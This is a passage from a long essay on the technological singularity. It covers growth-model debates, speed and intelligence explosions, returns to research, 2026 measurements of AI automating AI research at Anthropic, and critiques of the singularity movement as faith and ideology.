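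The early data are poor as well. Hanson had only two population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC. His figures for the next several thousand years were ones that the economist Michael Kremer had also used. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BC to "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book. He was mainly arguing against a rival theory, that growth has sped up continuously, and he found a single jump around the Industrial Revolution at least as likely. But if only that jump is well documented, Hanson has only one example to predict the next jump from.

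David Roodman, who had modelled long-run growth himself, replied that growth in jumps is no reason to feel safe. He reasoned that if one jump brings doubling times of weeks, by the same logic another will follow only days later, with doubling times of seconds. This follows from the pattern, but it also suggests that the pattern must break at some point, perhaps before the next jump. A report by Open Philanthropy concluded more cautiously that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another acceleration. The historical record is compatible with Hanson's scenario but doesn't make it likely, so the case for it depends on what emulations could do.

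### Work that does not speed up

A mind that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for things to happen. Let s be the share of a project's time that goes on waiting for experiments, deliveries or machines. If only the thinking speeds up, the whole project becomes

1 / (s + (1 − s)/1,000)

times faster. When waiting takes up half the time, the project goes only twice as fast. With a tenth it goes ten times as fast, and with a hundredth about ninety times.

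Hanson wrote in 1994 that the number of uploads could grow only as fast as factories could make brains and bodies for them. At first most physical processes would still run at human speed, so very fast uploads might not be worth the extra hardware. Later, he suggested, uploads could use smaller bodies, which move faster. A body 7 millimetres tall would keep up with a mind running about 260 times faster than normal. It would need about 16 watts, enough to make it "glow like Tinkerbell". Smaller bodies would not speed up other physical processes, such as steel cooling or crops growing.

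This limit may also apply to computing research, even though its experiments are programs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested this with data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one of its two models, which allows for the growing size of experiments, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power is about zero, meaning that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without a matching increase in computing power. The other model is more favourable to a speed-up. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the same uncertainty, which arises because small experiments may not show what works in the largest systems. The shortage would be worse for emulated researchers, since they would need computers to think as well as to run their experiments.

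Physical work is a separate obstacle. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) divides an economy into tasks, some of which are bottlenecks. Output cannot grow without limit unless people or machines do more and more of each bottleneck task, or each extra unit of it becomes more and more valuable. If some essential physical task is impossible to automate, people keep working no matter how much computing power there is. This result depends on the assumption that such a task exists, and nobody has identified a physical task that machines could never do.

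*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the need for physical work would hold back growth only temporarily. Artificial minds could design robots and direct the human workers who build them, and the rewards for automating manual work would be enormous. This is a good answer to the claim that physical work would stop growth for good, but it does not show that the economy could double as quickly as Hanson estimates. For an economy to double every month, its mines, power stations and factories must produce enough to duplicate themselves every month. An advanced computer chip now takes about three months to manufacture, and a new chip factory takes two years or more to build. Fast minds might redesign both processes, but they would have to use the old factories to build and test the first new ones.

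## Whether machines smarter than humans would speed up their own improvement

Hanson's argument for faster growth would hold even if no machine ever became more intelligent than a person. Vernor Vinge thought greater intelligence was central, because he expected minds smarter than human ones to make still smarter minds, faster each time.

### Vinge's argument

Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In a one-page column for the magazine Omni in January 1983, he predicted, with hardly any argument, that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a kind of singularity, "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He complained that this prospect made it almost impossible to write a realistic story set more than a century ahead, unless a nuclear war held technology back.

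Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, the magazine version of his best-known essay, compared the coming change to the rise of humans among the animals. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which has to try out every change in the real world. People can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected machines that run such simulations at far higher speeds to leave people as far behind as people had left other animals. He added Good's point that these machines could create still more intelligent ones, in even less time.

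The comparison makes one large jump in intelligence plausible. It provides little evidence about whether a second and third would follow quickly, because no species has yet redesigned its own brain.

Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence:

- computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users count as superhuman;
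- biological improvements to the human intellect.

Vinge's list does not include simulating a brain. The third route is the closest, because he discussed connecting computers to the optic nerve at about a million bits a second, but this would add to a living brain rather than copy it.

Vinge considered uploading in 1998, in a discussion on the Extropians email list in which Finney (1998) and Hanson also took part. He granted that uploading "sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments", but he thought its simplest form would produce only what he called weak superhumanity, a human mind running faster. In 1993 he had asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. When he ranked his scenarios in 1998, he put first a very sudden takeoff starting from computing spread across many small devices. He put second a scenario with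 no singularity, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of large software. The ranking did not mention uploading.

Vinge needed to know how much computing power would match the brain's in order to predict when superhuman intelligence would arrive. Three of his four routes to it depended on better computers, and he based his date on the steady improvement in hardware. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described a 1992 workshop at the computer company Thinking Machines, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. A few thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, in which case computers could be ten billion times less powerful than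 the brain.

Vinge wrote that if that last group was right, there might never be a singularity. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further progress. His forecast therefore depended on the brain being a fairly modest computer, though it didn't require anyone to simulate a brain.

Vinge (2005) later suggested that the singularity might also fail to happen if the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Software on a computer a million times as powerful as some basic machine would then be only twice as effective as software on a computer a thousand times as powerful.

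Hanson had already disputed the link between hardware and progress in the 1998 discussion. He argued that progress sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains stayed at the same speed, but hardly sped up at all in the twentieth century, when computers became vastly faster. Finney answered that computers were still too small a part of the world's total brainpower to make much difference, but would dominate it within a few decades. Hanson replied that even then computing power would double only about every two years, which might be too slow for the runaway Vinge described. Hanson's reply holds only if the doubling time stays the same after computers take over designing computers.

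### Doublings that get shorter

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff dropped that assumption in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a very short version of the argument in 1996. Chalmers quotes it and calls the result a "speed explosion". Suppose engineers take two years to double the speed of computers. Once AI systems with human ability do the engineering, their first doubling also takes two years. But they now run on computers twice as fast, so their next two years of work take only one year on the calendar. The one after that takes six months:

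2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

An infinite number of doublings would take four years in total. If the designers could move to faster hardware continuously, without waiting for each doubling to finish, the total would be 2 / ln 2, or about 2.9 years. Moravec found the same hyperbolic growth when he assumed in his equations that computers did the research.

In this argument the machines become faster but never more intelligent, so Chalmers distinguishes the speed explosion from Good's intelligence explosion and points out that either could happen without the other. They could also combine. If each new machine were twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent than the last, and nothing stopped the process, both speed and intelligence would exceed every finite level within the same four years.

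The argument is worth taking seriously even if machines could never become infinitely fast. After ten doublings, with only a day and a half of the four years left, they would run about a thousand times as fast as at the start. A physical limit at that speed would prevent further doublings but would not delay the first ten.

A more practical problem with the timetable is that new chips have to be manufactured. The tenth doubling would have to take about 34 hours, including that manufacturing. Making an advanced chip takes three months. If that time is part of each cycle, starting with the first two-year one, and faster thinking can't shorten it, the doublings take 2 years, 1.13, 0.69, 0.47 and so on, but never less than 0.25. Speed would end up rising sixteenfold a year, but this would be exponential growth, which never reaches infinity.

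The other assumption is that each doubling takes the designers the same amount of work. Bloom and colleagues found that this has not been true of computer chips.

### How fast ideas run out

Economists use a number, r, to describe research that gets harder. It is the number of times capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the work ever done on a technology makes it four times as good. If r is 0.5, the total work has to quadruple for the technology to become twice as good.

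To double capability once, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Suppose that machines do all the research, and that machines twice as capable do it twice as fast. Each doubling then takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Everything depends on whether this is more or less than one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

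| r | Years for the first four doublings | Time for endless doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | infinite |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | infinite |
| 1.2 | 1, 0.89, 0.79, 0.71 | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | 3.4 years |
| 5 | 1, 0.57, 0.33, 0.19 | 2.3 years |

Progress is exponential when r = 1. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting better. As long as r stays above 1, progress speeds up without limit. Solomonoff and Yudkowsky's series is the extreme case in which r is infinite, so ideas never get harder to find.

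The model also shows that an explosion can happen even as ideas get much harder to find. In the chip industry, research effort rose 18-fold in 43 years, or about 7 percent a year, while transistor density rose about 35 percent a year. Dividing the growth rate of density by that of research effort gives an r of about 5. By this measure, chips would have been well suited to a speed explosion if computers had done all the research and factories had added no delay. For the US economy as a whole, the same method gives an r of only about a third.

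But the value of r for transistors does not quite fit the argument, because doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not make a machine twice as good at designing chips. Most of the serious objections to an intelligence explosion concern this gap between transistor count and design ability.

### Limits to speed and intelligence

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer and later founded a company to study the brain, gave two reasons in IEEE Spectrum in 2008 for expecting no singularity. The first was that computers can only get so large and fast, so self-improving machines would reach the same end point as ordinary progress: "we'd just get there a bit faster". The second was that intelligence comes largely from training and experience, which take time.

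The strength of the first objection depends on how far away the limits are, and Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while processors run at billions of cycles a second, so there is no obvious reason for machines to stop just above the human level. Getting there "a bit faster" also matters a great deal if it means decades of change in a few years. Hawkins's point about training is harder to dismiss. One machine's training can be copied to a million others, which avoids most of the work of educating people one at a time. But someone still has to train the first machine, and if it needs experience of the outside world, it can't learn faster than the events it needs to observe.

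Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, collected several objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). The first is that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Vinge himself used this example, and it counts against the speed argument only if the machines start out unable to do the research needed to improve themselves, because a human researcher who thought faster would get more research done.

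Walsh also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving one's ability to do it. A program may translate better every year without getting better at writing translation programs. The distinction holds for most programs, but an AI trained to do AI research would be improving at the task that produces better AI.

His objection from diminishing returns is more general. If each improvement is half as large as the one before, endless improvements add up to only twice the first. A process can therefore improve itself forever without getting far from where it started. Chalmers had replied to a similar objection in 2010 by arguing that small differences in ability can produce large differences in results. He suggested that Turing, who helped invent the computer, achieved far more than an average person without being enormously more intelligent.

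Turing's example is weak evidence, because he also had an excellent education, colleagues and a large body of mathematics to build on. Many very able people have designed nothing memorable.

The philosopher David Thorstad made the most detailed case against such a speed-up in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that the hypothesis requires machine intelligence to grow faster and faster over many rounds of improvement, and that such a strong claim needs strong evidence. He doubts it will because good ideas get harder to find, some part of the process is likely to become a bottleneck, and resources are finite. He adds that computing power has grown exponentially for decades, while what computers can do with it has often grown only linearly. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found this pattern in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding.

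But whether growth is linear depends on the units. In chess ratings, every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a rating that rises linearly means odds that rise exponentially. Intelligence has no natural unit either, which undermines confident claims on both sides. The returns model depends on how much more research a better machine gets done, which nobody could measure until recently because machines did hardly any research.

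### Explosions in software alone

If new chips take months to make and factories take years, an intelligence explosion might happen in software first, since programmers can copy a better program to existing machines in minutes. Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was the main obstacle to AI, and that extending the hardware trend was therefore a poor way to predict when AI would arrive.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg's *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) compares what would happen if hardware or software were the last obstacle to human-level AI. If hardware is the obstacle, the first human-level AI will need the most expensive computers in existence, and only a few copies will be able to run. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas, and whoever finds the last one can run many AI researchers at once.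 For example, if hardware becomes good enough 17.5 years before the software does, and computing power per dollar doubles every 21 months, the money that would have paid for one AI researcher at the start of that period will pay for about a thousand by the end. On this argument, slow progress in software would make the change more abrupt when it came, although people often cite it as a reason to expect a gradual one.

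Whether software progress would speed up or slow down depends on whether r for software is above or below 1. Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated r from past progress in several fields and found about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and more than 1 for computer vision, with wide uncertainty. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a median of about 1.2 for AI software at the point when AI does all the research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one at about 60 percent, and more than ten years at about 20 percent. Because their median is so close to 1, a small error in r could change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

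Limited computing power makes the condition harder to meet, because AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. If thinking and experiments matter equally, research output can be modelled as the square root of their product. With a fixed number of chips, machines that think twice as fast then do research only √2 times as fast, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 2. At exactly 2, the doublings that took 1, 0.71 and 0.5 years in the table take a year each. If extra thinking is useless without extra experiments, as in the less favourable model fitted to data from AI companies, there is no explosion at any r.

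The usual reply is that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This helps with experiments on small systems, but much less if researchers can learn what works only by training the largest ones, because companies expand those to use whatever computing power they have.

### Measuring what AI can do in research

By 2026 AI systems were doing a good deal of AI research, so researchers could study part of this question with evidence as well as theory. The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A ten-hour horizon does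 not mean that the model works for ten hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

Time horizons doubled about every seven months at first, and about every four months from around 2024. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Publicly available models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks whose answers a computer could check.

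A feedback loop would shorten the doubling time in this way, but so could other changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of ability and finds that progress on three sped up around the time companies introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in text before answering. These models improve two to three times as fast as earlier ones. The fourth measure shows no acceleration. A single change in how people build AI could explain this pattern, even if AI did not contribute to its own improvement.

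Models did poorly on some of the new METR tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models largely on problems whose answers a program can check, and deciding what to investigate next isn't one of them.

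In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported an experiment in which AI agents ran a research project themselves. The project addressed an AI safety problem, whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed about 23 percent of the performance gap between the weaker model and a model trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

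Anthropic also tested whether models can choose what to do next. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged the suggestions. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the results show improvement between models but do not show that models have better judgement than people.

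The results fit together fairly well. Models can search very effectively when given a clear score to improve. In another of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Models are much less reliable when nobody has specified what a good result would be.

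### How much of its own development Claude does

According to Anthropic's own data, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company added to its products and research tools in May 2026. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

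A July note by METR (2026) shows how to turn such a figure into an estimate of useful output. In the simplest model it considers, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, a researcher's total output is

code^a × everything else^(1 − a),

where a is the importance of code. If a were one third and everything else stayed the same, eight times as much code would only double the total, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If code and other work depend on each other more closely than this, the gain is smaller still.

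In September 2026 Anthropic published a more direct measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its scale runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. At the second-highest level, AI leads the work and people supervise. By August, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the work. It did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

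To get these figures, Anthropic extracted about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents, then sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how people carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to judge how much that product did. The rise since February is too large to dismiss as a grading error, but the 26 percent is less exact than it looks. It is also weak evidence of how much faster the work goes, because the remaining tasks may be the ones that limit its speed.

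There is some evidence that machines are already speeding up their own improvement. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, employees' interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even outside the technical teams, an employee who read everything the agents produced would spend half the working week on it. Human attention had become the bottleneck, and employees were responding by building tools to monitor the agents. If AI takes over more of the checking too, the bottleneck will move again.

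### Whether progress has sped up

METR tried to measure the overall effect by working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on about fifteen interviews and internal data about models, computing power and staff. Its main measure is an index that combines scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

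METR tentatively judged that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it. But other ways of analysing the test scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that outsiders can't check this because Anthropic removed that analysis.

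If progress has really doubled, the researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the doubling in three steps:

1. A model's capability depends on its software and on the computing power used to train it. If the two used to contribute equally and computing power grows as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to improve twice as fast, since 1 + 3 = 2 × (1 + 1). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a factor of two to three.
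2. Better software takes both thinking and experiments. If they matter equally and the supply of experiments does not speed up, thinking has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This brings Cotra's estimate for today to about ten times.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which agrees surprisingly well. But people are poor judges of their own productivity. In an earlier survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was four times, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for not explaining what it asked or how long people spent on their answers.

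Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on r, which cannot be determined from a single doubling of the pace. Handing research to machines produces a burst of progress even when r is below 1, but it then fades as ideas run out. To show that the acceleration compounds, METR would have to repeat its measurement and find that the pace had kept rising without a matching rise in computing power.

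### Early and late forecasts

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming superintelligent soon after. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of that timeline. Cotra writes that a naive reading of METR's report suggests much earlier dates than most outside researchers, including those who wrote *AI 2027*, have projected.

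Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on automation that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the trend he extended covers only a short period, since Claude led less than 1 percent of the work as recently as February 2026.

Ege Erdil, who had helped estimate r for software, gave a much later date on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025. He expected AI that could replace any remote worker around 2045, and he did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. He thought AI progress had depended heavily on increasing computing power, so adding researchers, even artificial ones, would not be enough. He made this forecast before METR's measurements at Anthropic, which are directly relevant to his argument.

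*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. AI companies own most of the relevant data and decide what to release.

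## The singularity movement and the charge that it is a faith

Hanson, Vinge, Finney and Yudkowsky debated the singularity in 1998 on the mailing list of the Extropians, a small group who also hoped to upload their minds, stop ageing and settle space. Several people on that list later founded or joined the institutes that turned the singularity into a research subject. Critics have concluded that this network is closer to a church than to a school of forecasting.

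### From a mailing list to institutes

Max More, a philosopher from Bristol, used the word "extropy" for the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) defined it as a measure of qualities such as intelligence, vitality and growth. He and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. Finney (1996) recalled joining the Extropian mailing list in August 1991, about when it began. The Observer (1995) described the members as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, most of them American.

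The group read and published the main writers on copying brains. Its ten recommended books included Moravec's *Mind Children*, and its magazine carried Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* and an article on uploading by Merkle.

In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, at first to speed up the creation of superhuman AI. Within a year he began to doubt that a very intelligent machine would automatically be kind, and turned to the problem of making one safe. Nick Bostrom, who had also written for the list, founded the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford in 2005. In 2009 Kurzweil and the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University, which despite its name offers short courses, mainly to executives. According to the East Bay Express, the neuroscientist Randal Koene and the physicist Suzanne Gildert founded Carboncopies in 2010 to promote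 research on minds that could run on something other than a brain.

These organisations shared speakers, donors and staff, but they wanted different things from brain simulation.

| Organisation | Active | Interest in brain simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Extropy Institute | early 1990s to 2006 | A way for members to survive |
| Singularity Institute | since 2000, under a new name since 2013 | Slight, since it expected people to design AI directly |
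| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 to 2024 | A research plan, and one possible route to superintelligence |
| Singularity University | since 2009 | One of many fast-moving technologies |
| Carboncopies | since 2010 | The main goal |

Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and the investor Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006, and the conference ran yearly until 2012. At the 2009 summit in New York, Sandberg presented the emulation roadmap, Chalmers spoke about uploading, and Koene argued that people needed whole brain emulation as a species and as individuals.

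The summits also led to investment. In his 2010 talk, the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis argued for building AI on what is known about the brain's systems, without copying the brain cell by cell. He and his colleague Shane Legg met Thiel through the summit, and Thiel became one of the first investors in their new company, DeepMind.

### What uploading offered

The Extropians' guide for newcomers covered both ideas but kept them apart. In their answer about the singularity, Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, described technological progress that feeds on itself and did not mention uploading. They used the brain only to find a date. They multiplied 10^11 neurons by 1,000 synapses each and 1,000 pulses a second to get 10^17 bits per second. For the cost of hiring one engineer, a company in 1998 could buy about 100 personal computers, which together managed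 about 2 × 10^12. Computers therefore had to improve 50,000-fold, or by about 16 doublings:

16 doublings × 2 years = 32 years, and 1998 + 32 = 2030.

The guide gave 2035 as the most common guess. That forecast would be the same if nobody could ever copy a brain.

The answer about uploading told members they could look forward to a version of Moravec's operation, in which tiny computers would replace their neurons. Members who might die too early for this could turn to cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later technology can revive them. The guide described being frozen as "the second-worst thing that can happen to you", the worst being to die without being frozen. It repeated Merkle's argument that a frozen person loses nothing if revival fails, because they would be dead anyway. Alcor, the cryonics organisation that More then ran, froze Finney's body after he died in 2014.

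In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (The Technium, 2007), Kevin Kelly described how believers in the singularity connected it to brain simulation. They expected the first superhuman AI to invent uploading for them, so they thought they only had to stay alive until it arrived. In Chalmers's emulation argument, by contrast, copying a brain comes before superhuman AI.

Kurzweil's health book *Transcend* sets out a plan for staying alive, which Zimmer summarises in *Can You Live Forever?*, a report on the 2009 summit: live another twenty years, use the medicine invented by then to live twenty more, and so on. Kurzweil also kept his dead father's letters and other papers in the hope of recreating him, and later had a chatbot built from his father's writings, which raises the diary problem again.

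In his talk at the summit, Chalmers took seriously the question of whether he would survive being uploaded. If an upload is conscious but is somebody else, he said, that is "Good for them, not so good for me." He also suggested that even an upload made after death might be good enough. People lose consciousness every night, and perhaps something like a new person begins each time they wake. If so, such an upload would offer as much survival as ordinary life does.

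Unlike a forecast about machines alone, a forecast that included uploading gave its audience a reason to expect to see that future, because it offered them a way to survive death and become superior minds themselves.

### The comparison with religion

The religion scholar Robert Geraci made the comparison most carefully in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He argued that ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic believers felt trapped in a corrupt world and expected a perfect one to replace it soon, where they would live in new, purified bodies. He found the same pattern in Moravec and Kurzweil, with biology as the corrupt world, a universe of computation as the perfect one, and machines as the new bodies. Geraci also thought these promises helped roboticists win prestige and funding.

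In *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), the philosopher John Gray argues that Kurzweil, like some Victorian scholars and Bolsheviks before him, wanted science to provide what religion had promised. The Victorians attended séances to collect evidence of life after death. The Bolsheviks hoped that science would one day raise the dead, and Gray connects this hope with the decision to preserve Lenin's body.

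The more damaging criticism is that the arguments are too weak for the confidence people place in them, since a belief can resemble religion and still be true. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argued this about uploading in *Software Immortals: Science or Faith?* (2012). Those who promise survival as software have to show that the software would be the same person, and she found their answers no better than older attempts to explain how a resurrected body could be the same person who died.

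Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello made a similar case about the intelligence explosion in *Belief in the Singularity is Fideistic* (2012). A fideist believes on faith, without claiming to have rational grounds. They compared the singularity with the miracles of Christianity, as a momentous event that is distant in time and that nobody now living has seen. Belief in such an event can rest on a proof or on observations, but they judged that the arguments from Good onwards supplied neither. They concluded that believers were fideists whether or not the singularity eventually happens.

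METR's measurements at Anthropic have since begun to provide the kind of evidence Bringsjord and his co-authors found missing, but no comparable evidence supports a confident date for uploading a person.

The science journalist John Horgan used neuroscience to argue that belief in the singularity is a faith. *The consciousness conundrum* (Horgan, 2008) reported that brain specialists found singularity enthusiasts naive, and he later updated the essay for Scientific American as *The Singularity and the Neural Code*. His main point is that nobody knows the neural code, the rules by which pulses become perceptions and memories. If only a neuron's rate of firing matters, the sequences 010101 and 100011 carry the same message, because each has three pulses, but if timing matters too, the messages differ. Other possible codes involve large groups of neurons firing in step, or single neurons that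 respond to one familiar face.

Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He also borrowed a thought experiment from the neurobiologist Steven Rose, in which a device records everything in Rose's brain as he watches a red bus. The recording still could not reveal what he feels, because his response depends on his whole history, including a bus that nearly ran him over as a child.

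This is a strong objection to reading minds and to Kurzweil's plan of extracting the brain's principles. It is weaker against literal copying, which aims to reproduce the effects of the near miss in Rose's brain without interpreting them. It does not apply to an intelligence explosion in machines built with little use of neuroscience. Horgan, like many believers, treated uploading and the singularity as one doctrine, but evidence against uploading is not evidence against the singularity.

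*Waiting for the Rapture*, an editorial in the same issue of IEEE Spectrum, accepted that engineers would eventually recreate consciousness in a machine but objected to the timescale. It said enthusiasts predicted fabulous advances "in a period so conveniently short" that they could hope to live for ever themselves.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and a pioneer of virtual reality, objected for a different reason. He denies that technology creates itself. People write programs and produce the examples that programs learn from. A translation program, for example, depends on the work of many human translators. Talk of a singularity that arrives on its own hides these people's role, which makes it easier not to pay them and harder to hold anyone responsible for the results. AI now does a growing share of AI research, which weakens Lanier's factual claim, but people still choose to build these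 systems and decide what to use them for.

### Ideology and money

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement, made the broadest political criticism in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping outlooks: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarizes their thesis that the values behind much of the effort to build general AI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

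Jaiswal (2025) summarises the evidence in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to surpass human limits, and the other six outlooks have close ties to it. The same people belong to several of the groups. All seven outlooks include the promise of a utopia, and many also include warnings of an apocalypse. Gebru and Torres quote racist statements by leading members. The best known is an email Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, for which he apologised in 2023. Billionaires such as Thiel and Elon Musk have given the movement money and influence. Gebru and Torres argue that the result harms people now, because nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything.

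Some of this history is undisputed. Roots of Progress quotes More himself as saying that two graduate students with no money started the Extropy Institute, before Silicon Valley "gave millions to organizations that grew out of our movement".

Whether the ideology drives the AI industry is harder to establish. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profit, but calls the ideology an equally important part of the explanation. Thiel's early investment in DeepMind supports this view, because general AI had no obvious way to make money in 2010. Profit is enough to explain most of the investment made after AI products began to sell. In an interview for Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres argues that these ideas deserve attention because of their political reach, citing Musk's role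 in the US government and Vice President JD Vance's ties to Thiel.

The science writer Adam Becker reached similar conclusions in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He says that belief in salvation through technology appeals to the very rich because it reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, justifies the endless growth of their companies, and promises an escape from all limits, including death.

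Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, replies that the label confuses the assumptions people share with the conclusions they reach. Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will shape the future, much as Republicans and Democrats both assume that citizens should vote. But Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan responds to the charge of religion by saying that there is nothing sinister in atheists looking for hope in a better world.

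### Motive and evidence

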